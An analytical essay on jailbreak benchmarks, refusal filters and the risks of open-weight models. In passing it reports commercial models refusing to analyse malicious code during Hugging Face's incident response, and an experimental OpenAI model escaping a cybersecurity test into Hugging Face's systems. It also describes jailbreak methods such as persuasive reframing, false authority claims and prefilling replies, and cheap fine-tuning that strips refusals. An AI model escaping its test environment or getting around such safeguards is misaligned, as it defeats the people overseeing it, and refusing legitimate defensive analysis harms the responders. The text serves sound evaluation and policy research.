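Weidener and colleagues interpret the odds ratio as a property of Anthropic's access path, which includes the model and any filters the service applies. Their main evidence is that 2,218 of the 2,223 Claude refusals (99.8%) had the same reason code, "safety policy". They think this points to a few standard refusal messages rather than a model reasoning about each case.

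That evidence is partly circular. The study recorded content-filter notices as refusals on safety-policy grounds without sending them to the judges. If most of Claude's refusals were filter notices, a figure near 100% would follow from that rule. Safety policy was also the most common reason recorded for other developers' refusals.

The filter notices are better evidence. Weidener and colleagues ran a separate control test with 15 prompts that any well-behaved model should refuse, five times each. All four Claude models refused all 75 times, and every refusal was a content-filter return. The refusals in this test therefore came from something outside the model's own writing, and Claude's perfect score doesn't show how the model would have responded without the filter. GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.6 and Grok 4.20 also scored 75 out of 75, while Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 refused once each.

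It isn't entirely clear whose filter produced the notices. Weidener and colleagues reached the models through Anthropic's own API, Amazon's Bedrock service and OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers. They attribute the notices to each of the three in different places. "Access path" is a suitably cautious term because it covers the host's filters as well as the developer's.

They offer a second kind of evidence from a follow-up test of four other system prompts on five of the models and 36 of the requests. Changing the system prompt may change a model's behaviour, whereas a separate filter could ignore the prompt. Claude Opus 4.7's refusal rate stayed between 94% and 100%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's between 81% and 87%. Amazon Nova Pro's rate was 0% under three of the prompts and 87% under one that told it to refuse when in doubt.

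This fits the filter explanation, but the test wasn't very fair. Opus 4.7 already refused nearly everything, so an instruction to refuse more could hardly raise its refusal rate. Nova Pro's rate started at zero, so permissive instructions couldn't lower it. A better comparison would have been a model that refuses often and shows no sign of a filter. If permissive prompts made that model comply while Claude kept refusing, the case for a filter would be stronger.

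Anyone with enough hardware can download Kimi K2.6's weights, run the same 141 prompts locally and count the refusals. If the refusal rate stays near 95%, the refusals come from the weights, but if it drops sharply, they came from the service. Nobody outside Anthropic can run this test on Claude.

The same difficulty applies to changes between versions. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33% of the benign requests and Opus 4.7 refused 77%. Applied Scientific Intelligence's online *RefusalBench* table later added Opus 4.8 at 57%. Two of the three judges had changed by then, but this may matter little for Claude, since filter notices don't go through the judges. The rise and the fall could each reflect new weights, a new filter or a new threshold on an old filter.

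### Three Claude models through one gateway

Rankings of jailbreak resistance have the same problem. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) compares Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and the newer Fable 5.1, all accessed through one hosted gateway. It expands the red-team study that counts a jailbreak only if four of five judges agree. An attacking model worked through 7,826 harmful goals using TAP, which rewrites prompts, and PAP, which tries once to reframe the request persuasively.

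Across both methods, the ASR was 2.7% for Fable 5, 5.8% for Opus 4.8 and 8.2% for Fable 5.1, the newest model. Opus 4.8 returned text in 91% of attempts, Fable 5.1 in 76% and Fable 5 in 56%. A judge can't score an empty reply as harmful, so Franco also calculated the ASR among attempts that got an answer.

For TAP, this nearly eliminated the difference between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5:

| TAP attacks | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
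|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, all attempts | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Attempts that got an answer (calculated from the two ASRs) | 84% | 52% | 73% |
| ASR among answered attempts | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |

Franco concludes that Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8 under TAP is mostly a higher refusal rate. That's a fair description of the service, but an empty reply could be a refusal by the model, a block by Fable 5's classifiers or a gateway fault, and Franco doesn't separate these causes.

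The ASR among answered attempts also doesn't measure the bare model's ASR, because it depends on which attacks a filter removed. Fable 5's 9.7% is higher than its ASR would be without the filter if the filter mostly removed clumsy attacks that the model would have refused anyway, and lower if it mostly removed attacks that would have worked. If all of Fable 5's empty replies under TAP came from a filter, then with the filter off and everything else the same, its ASR could be anywhere from 5% (if the model refused every blocked attack) to 53% (if it complied with all of them). The same calculation gives 9 to 36% for Fable 5.1 and 9 to 24% for Opus 4.8. These ranges overlap too much for the results to rank the three models' training.

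Franco puts more weight on PAP, where the differences persist among answered attempts (3.1% for Opus 4.8, 0.7% for Fable 5 and 9.5% for Fable 5.1). He describes this as a real loss of robustness from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1. Users of the service do seem to get a less robust system, but a filter could still explain the difference. About 39% of the PAP attempts on Fable 5 got no answer. An effective output filter removes the harmful replies, so the remaining replies look safe even if the underlying model is easy to persuade. Fable 5.1 could have similar training to Fable 5 and a narrower filter.

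The results by subject also hint at filters that cover only some subjects. Attacks seeking help with exploit development succeeded 22% of the time on Opus 4.8 and never on either Fable model. Cybersecurity is one of the subjects for which Anthropic gave Fable 5 additional classifiers. Those classifiers don't cover the subjects where attacks succeeded most often, which were misinformation for Fable 5 (22%) and psychological manipulation for Fable 5.1 (46%). However, Anthropic may also have trained the models harder on cybersecurity.

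Franco says that production safeguards such as output filters are "not modelled" and would reduce real-world success further, but also says the models were tested "in hardened configurations", so readers can't tell which protections were on. If Fable 5's usual classifiers were active, the 2.7% already includes their effect, and lowering it further to account for them would count that effect twice.

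Franco also used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1 than against the other two models, so some of the apparent decline in robustness may be due to a better attacker. He argues that this can't be the whole explanation, because attack success on child-safety goals under TAP fell by nearly half from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, and a stronger attacker shouldn't make a target look safer. He still treats the direction of the change as more reliable than its size. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would show how much the attacker contributed, and testing both models with their filters off would show whether the change was in the weights.

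### What evaluators need from developers

The most useful thing a developer can provide is access to the model with its filters off, through the same API as the public version, which doesn't require sharing the weights. When OpenAI tested Claude models over a public API in 2025, Anthropic relaxed some of the safeguards outside the models, which OpenAI describes as common practice in tests of dangerous capabilities. Testers of jailbreak resistance could use the same arrangement to compare a model with and without its filters.

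Four other things would help:

- **A helpful-only version**, so that the tester can measure how many attacks would produce harmful help if nothing stopped them.
- **A record for each request** of which safeguards flagged it, whether another model answered, and what the model wrote before an output filter withheld it.
- **A fixed configuration** for the length of the test, or at least notice of any change.
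- **A promise not to keep the tester's prompts**, so that the company can't train on them before a later test.

Some companies already make the last of these commitments. The Future of Life Institute quotes Anthropic as saying that external evaluators use its API with settings that prevent the company from storing content.

### What a report should disclose

Testers can make robustness easier to attribute without waiting for developers. Ubicloud, a cloud company that compared open-weight models with Claude Opus 4.8, lists the endpoint it used for each model. It also excludes prompts that the provider blocked from its success rates and reports them separately. Readers need to know about this exclusion because it changes the result. If a service blocks 40 of 100 prompts and 6 of the rest succeed, the ASR is 6% with the blocked prompts included and 10% without them. The lower rate measures how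 often attacks succeed against the whole service, while the higher one covers only the prompts that reached the model.

A report on jailbreak resistance should therefore include at least the following:

- the exact model version, the service or host through which the tester reached it, and the dates
- each known safeguard, marked as on, off or unknown
- the system prompt and the model settings
- whether the attacks were direct or transferred, and the surrogate if there was one
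- separate counts of input blocks, withheld replies, refusals, empty replies, answers from a fallback model and successful attacks
- the rule for turning those counts into an ASR

"Unknown" is an acceptable entry for a closed service, and more useful than leaving the entry blank. If "input filter" is marked "unknown", readers know they can't use the attack success rate to support a claim about the model's training.

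Published test results have often left out such basic details. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) complained in *HELM Safety* that outside safety tests were often opaque. Their example was the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), which had published results for five models without naming them. Testers now usually name the model, but many still don't say which safeguards were active.

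#### Why developers hold details back

Developers have good reasons not to publish everything. An attacker who knows how a filter works can design prompts to avoid it, as Xin and colleagues did with OpenAI's moderation filter. A log of which safeguard caught each attempt would help an attacker even more than a general description, because it would show which part of the prompt to change next. A helpful-only model is dangerous if someone steals access to it. Companies may also want to keep a cheap and effective filter from competitors, or avoid describing a system they expect to change within weeks.

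These reasons justify keeping thresholds, training examples and request-level logs from the public, but not from a vetted evaluator working under a confidentiality agreement. They are much weaker reasons to conceal whether a filter was on. Attackers can often work that out from the block messages, so the secrecy mostly affects readers of the results. A developer could publish ASRs with filters on and off without explaining how the filters work, although the filters-off figure might embarrass the developer.

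RefusalBench has a partial solution for details too sensitive to release. Weidener and colleagues withhold the text of their 15 control prompts but publish the selection criteria, each model's results and a cryptographic hash of every prompt. A hash is a short code calculated from a text, and changing even one character of the text changes the code. Anyone who later gets the prompts through an approved channel can therefore confirm that they are the originals. A developer could likewise publish a hash of its filter configuration with each set of results. If the hash changed between two tests of the same model, readers would know that a difference in ASR might have come from the filters.

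## Does a lower attack success rate mean less risk of misuse?

In OpenAI's own tests, gpt-oss-120b gave unsafe replies to about 1.4% of jailbreak attempts. Before releasing it, OpenAI also trained a version that refused almost nothing, to find out what an attacker could do with the weights. An attack success rate (ASR) measured with prompts doesn't cover attacks that retrain the model. It also doesn't cover what a company can do after a jailbreak succeeds on its service, such as fixing the weakness or banning the account. The difference in misuse risk between an open and a closed model can therefore be larger than the difference in their ASRs. But risk also depends on the model's capabilities, and a model that will answer anything may still be of little use to an attacker.

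### Removing the refusals

Someone with a model's weights can use any jailbreak that works on it, retrain it, or edit its parameters. Their chance of getting harmful help is therefore at least as high as the attack success rate of the best jailbreak, and often much higher, which is why CAISI treats its open-weight results as a lower bound. The attack success rate can also understate the risk from a closed model, since a better jailbreak may exist, but attackers on a closed model can usually only use prompts.

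Removing refusals doesn't seem difficult. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI used further reinforcement learning to bring gpt-oss-120b's refusals of unsafe prompts to nearly 0% while leaving its general ability intact. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), a blog post about Anthropic's analysis of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, puts the cost of removing that model's safeguards at about $1,200. Only one person has to pay this, because they can then publish the altered weights for everyone else. Wallace and colleagues point out that "uncensored" versions of many open models are already public.

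A low ASR still gives some protection. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, far too many for an ordinary computer, so many people will use a company's hosted copy, which they can't alter. Others will give up after a few refusals. These people will find an open model with an ASR of 5% harder to misuse than one with an ASR of 90%, but the difference hardly matters for an attacker with some money and skill.

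### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

If refusals can't be relied on, the important question about an open model is what it can do without them. Wallace and colleagues tried to answer this for gpt-oss-120b before its release in August 2025. They played the part of an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. Using OpenAI's own training methods, they removed the refusals, then trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another in cybersecurity.

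They compared the biology version with a version of OpenAI's closed o3 that didn't refuse, which stood in for what someone might get by jailbreaking o3. They also compared it with three open models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

The ordinary gpt-oss scored zero on a test of written answers about biological threats because it refused to answer. The retrained version scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%, but it did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. On OpenAI's four biology tests, the retrained version scored one point higher than o3 on one and lower on the other three. SecureBio ran four more tests and found it about level with o3 on average and 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing.

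The cyber results were much weaker. The original model never refused the cyber tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Extra training raised its score on professional-level hacking challenges only slightly, within the margin of error. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

OpenAI's safety advisory group concluded that even the retrained model didn't reach the company's "High" capability level in either field. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. On most of the biology tests, another open model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss, so OpenAI expected the release to add little to what attackers could already get. This argument assumed that the refusals were gone, so it didn't depend on the 1.4% jailbreak rate.

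OpenAI had an interest in the outcome, since it was testing its own model against its own threshold. But Wallace and colleagues didn't retrain the rival open models, so they probably underestimated what those models could do and overestimated how much gpt-oss would add, which works against the company. A more serious problem is that their training data was fairly small and their tools were simple, while attackers can keep the weights for years and apply methods that didn't exist in 2025.

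Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that comparing each release with existing models also has a drawback. A series of open models could together reach a dangerous level of risk even if each adds only a little. They recommend considering a model's absolute risk as well.

### Stronger open models

OpenAI's conclusion covered one model in 2025, and open models have since become much better at cyberattacks. Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights in August 2026. Anthropic then compared it with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had shared only with selected organisations because of its hacking ability. Vonk gives these results:

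| Test | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Complete exploits for known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 50 of 410 attempts | 56 of 410 attempts |
| Full control of open-source programs, 100 tasks | 4% | 6% |

Both differences are small enough to be due to chance. On the second test, GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had both scored zero.

The security research firm Irregular also tested GLM-5.3, which completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, though GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models. OpenAI used different scenarios, so the results don't exactly measure progress since gpt-oss. But it is no longer safe to assume that an open model without refusals couldn't do much in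 cybersecurity.

GLM-5.3 also had weak refusals. In Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same attacks never succeeded against "safeguarded" Claude models. An attacker who can succeed that often with a prompt has little reason to spend $1,200 on retraining.

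### What a company can do after a jailbreak

Most jailbreak tests end once the judge has scored the reply. On a real service, the company may notice the attempt later and ban the account. It can also change a filter or retrain the model so that the jailbreak stops working for everyone.

Some invented numbers show how much bans could matter. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt succeeds and *b* the chance that the company bans the account after any given attempt. An account then lasts for 1/*b* attempts on average and produces

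*p* / *b* harmful answers.

If *p* is 20% and *b* is 5%, an account lasts for 20 attempts on average and yields four harmful answers. A project that needs 40 answers therefore uses about ten accounts. Someone running an open model with the same 20% ASR, and so the same leaderboard score, also needs about 200 attempts but no accounts.

The calculation overstates how much bans protect against misuse, because attackers can buy or steal accounts and may go unnoticed for days. A ban also can't take back an answer, so it helps little when a single answer is enough to do the damage. Bans are more useful against a project that needs many answers, such as building a biological weapon.

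Patches have limits too, since experts can look for a new jailbreak after each fix, as they did with GPT-5.6. A patch still makes attackers start again, but nobody can impose one on people who already have the weights.

### An unpatched jailbreak in DeepSeek-V4-Pro

A company that can patch a weakness won't always do so. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test*, tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro on requests about cyberattacks, terrorism, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The model refused every plain request. Three jailbreaks then succeeded almost every time:

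| Attack | Success rate | Attacker's time |
|---|---|---|
| Public jailbreak written for DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | About 15 minutes |
| False claim of special authority | 99.6% | About 45 minutes |
| Supplying the start of the model's reply | 99.6% | About 150 minutes |

The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its usual ability in biology, chemistry and coding, so its answers were useful as well as compliant. Someone who tested the model only with plain requests would have thought it very safe.

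The public jailbreak had circulated on social media when V3.2 was DeepSeek's current model, and it worked unchanged on V4-Pro. Struppek and colleagues tested it on DeepSeek's official API, where DeepSeek could have filtered it out. DeepSeek could also have trained the new model to resist a jailbreak that was already public. The result is therefore better evidence that DeepSeek didn't fix the problem than that it couldn't. Struppek and colleagues present it as a danger inherent to open weights, because developers can't patch copies that people have already downloaded. That is true of the copies, and each one of V4-Pro will keep this weakness unless its owner addresses it.

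Being able to patch a closed model reduces risk only if the company does so. Closed developers can be just as lax as open ones, since the attacks that worked on Grok 4.5 came mostly from public material.

### One open model on several services

"Open" describes how a developer released a model, and companies can still run it behind filters. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters in August 2026 that Z.ai screens risky requests to GLM-5.3, monitors the model's work, and has trained it to reject malicious tasks. The screening and monitoring run on Z.ai's servers, so a downloaded copy has the training but not the other two protections. Another host may add its own filters or none. GLM-5.3 can therefore have a different ASR on each service that offers it, and another on a private machine.

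There is little evidence on how large these differences are. *JailbreakBench* found almost no difference between a local copy and a hosted one, but the host may not have been filtering anything. More recent tests didn't compare local and hosted copies. CAISI and Artificial Analysis ran open models on machines they controlled, while Struppek and colleagues used only DeepSeek's API. The tests also used different attacks, so subtracting one result from another wouldn't isolate the effect of the host.

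The host can't have mattered much for the three attacks on V4-Pro. They succeeded almost every time on DeepSeek's own service, so any filters DeepSeek had on rarely stopped them, and the success rate on a local copy could hardly have been higher. The host may matter more for GLM-5.3, or when the host has good filters. Testers could find out without any developer's help by running the same attacks, with the same settings, on a local copy and on several hosts.

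### The dispute over releasing weights

GLM-5.3 became the main example in a wider dispute over open models. Z.ai warned that the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company withheld the weights for two weeks and gave selected security partners access while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. It then released the weights under the MIT licence, which allows nearly any use. According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai argued that advanced tools for cyber defence should be available to smaller security teams and open-source developers, rather than controlled by a few closed-model companies.

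#### The case against

Critics stress that nobody can undo the release of a model's weights. Anthropic could suspend Claude Fable 5 after a reported jailbreak, but Z.ai can't suspend GLM-5.3.

Fasano and colleagues also argue that restricting a model gives defenders time. Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had a comparable model. They think GLM-5.3's lax safeguards significantly increase the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors, though they accept that defenders can benefit from the model too.

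Anthropic sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's, so it has a commercial reason to make this case. But CAISI and Irregular both ranked GLM-5.3 as the strongest open model they had tested for cyberattacks, so the claim about its ability doesn't rest on Anthropic alone. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, describes the dispute as one between Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who wants the United States to develop more open models. Nvidia has a commercial interest too, because it sells the chips that people use to run open models.

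#### The case for

One argument for open models is that outsiders can inspect them. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), written by a company that releases open models, calls safe ones public goods because they let many people work on safety and inspect training choices. Some experts compare them with Linux, the open-source operating system, whose users find and fix its flaws. Outside researchers have learned a lot from open weights, and most of the experiments on refusal directions and transfer would have been impossible without them. But the comparison with Linux is weaker for repairs, because Linux users usually want the latest fix, whereas someone who wants a model's help with an attack will keep the vulnerable version.

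Another argument is that the people who deploy a model can make it safe. Avijit Ghosh, who works on AI policy at Hugging Face, told Hall that safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model, including what an AI agent has permission to do (*China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*). This is a good argument about honest deployers, but not about attackers.

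Defenders of open models also worry about concentrated power. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, questions leaving the most powerful systems to a few companies, and doubts that American restrictions would stop capable models from spreading. *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, published by the Journal of Democracy in December 2026, argues that activists need open models to fight authoritarianism. This argument is about who decides what a model will refuse, so an ASR has no bearing on it.

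An incident in the summer of 2026 shows what can go wrong when companies with closed models make that decision. An experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into Hugging Face's systems. Hall reports that Hugging Face first tried to investigate with commercial American models, but they refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so it used a Chinese open-weight model instead. Those refusals would have looked like good security on a jailbreak leaderboard, but they hindered Hugging Face's response to the attack.

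#### How much harm has followed?

In *GLM-5.3*, Blanco (2026) reports the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's reply to Anthropic. By October 6, more than a month after Z.ai released the weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model, which Lambert thinks weakens the case for banning open models.

The lack of known attacks using GLM-5.3 after a month is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but not much. A month is a short time for attackers to plan an attack and for investigators to discover it and trace it to a particular model. Attackers who run the model on their own machines also leave no records with an AI company, so their misuse is harder to detect than misuse of Claude or ChatGPT. There may have been no attacks, or a few that investigators haven't linked to GLM-5.3.

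The two sides also make different comparisons. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* proposes judging open models by their marginal risk, the risk they add to that from closed models and existing technology. GLM-5.3 adds a lot of risk compared with GLM-5.2, which scored zero on one of Anthropic's tests. It adds less for an expert who can already jailbreak a strong closed model in a few hours, but may add a lot for a novice who can't. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* would permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only if they pose an unacceptable risk that cheaper measures can't reduce. That puts the burden of proof on critics, who will often have to make their case before any harm is visible, because the weights will already be public if they wait for proof.

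#### Possible compromises

In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) calls on the US government to make safer open-weight models a national priority, so that the world doesn't depend on Chinese ones. Better refusals would help people who use these models as released, but someone with the weights could still remove the refusals. The proposal would do more to reduce deliberate misuse if developers could make safeguards hard to remove.

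Developers can't yet reliably make open models resist misuse. They can leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. OpenAI roughly halved the text from several biology datasets for gpt-oss, but the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, which had no such reduction. Removing the material completely might work better. Researchers are also trying to build models that resist tampering, but *Media Monitor* mentions a recent preprint that found no current method withstands every attack.

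Many experts prefer staged release, in which a developer starts with restricted access and opens the model further as evidence of its safety accumulates. Thinking Machines Lab also supports it. Z.ai did a short version with GLM-5.3, giving its partners access two weeks before attackers could get the model too. Anthropic's partners had Mythos Preview for roughly four months before anyone could download a model of similar ability.
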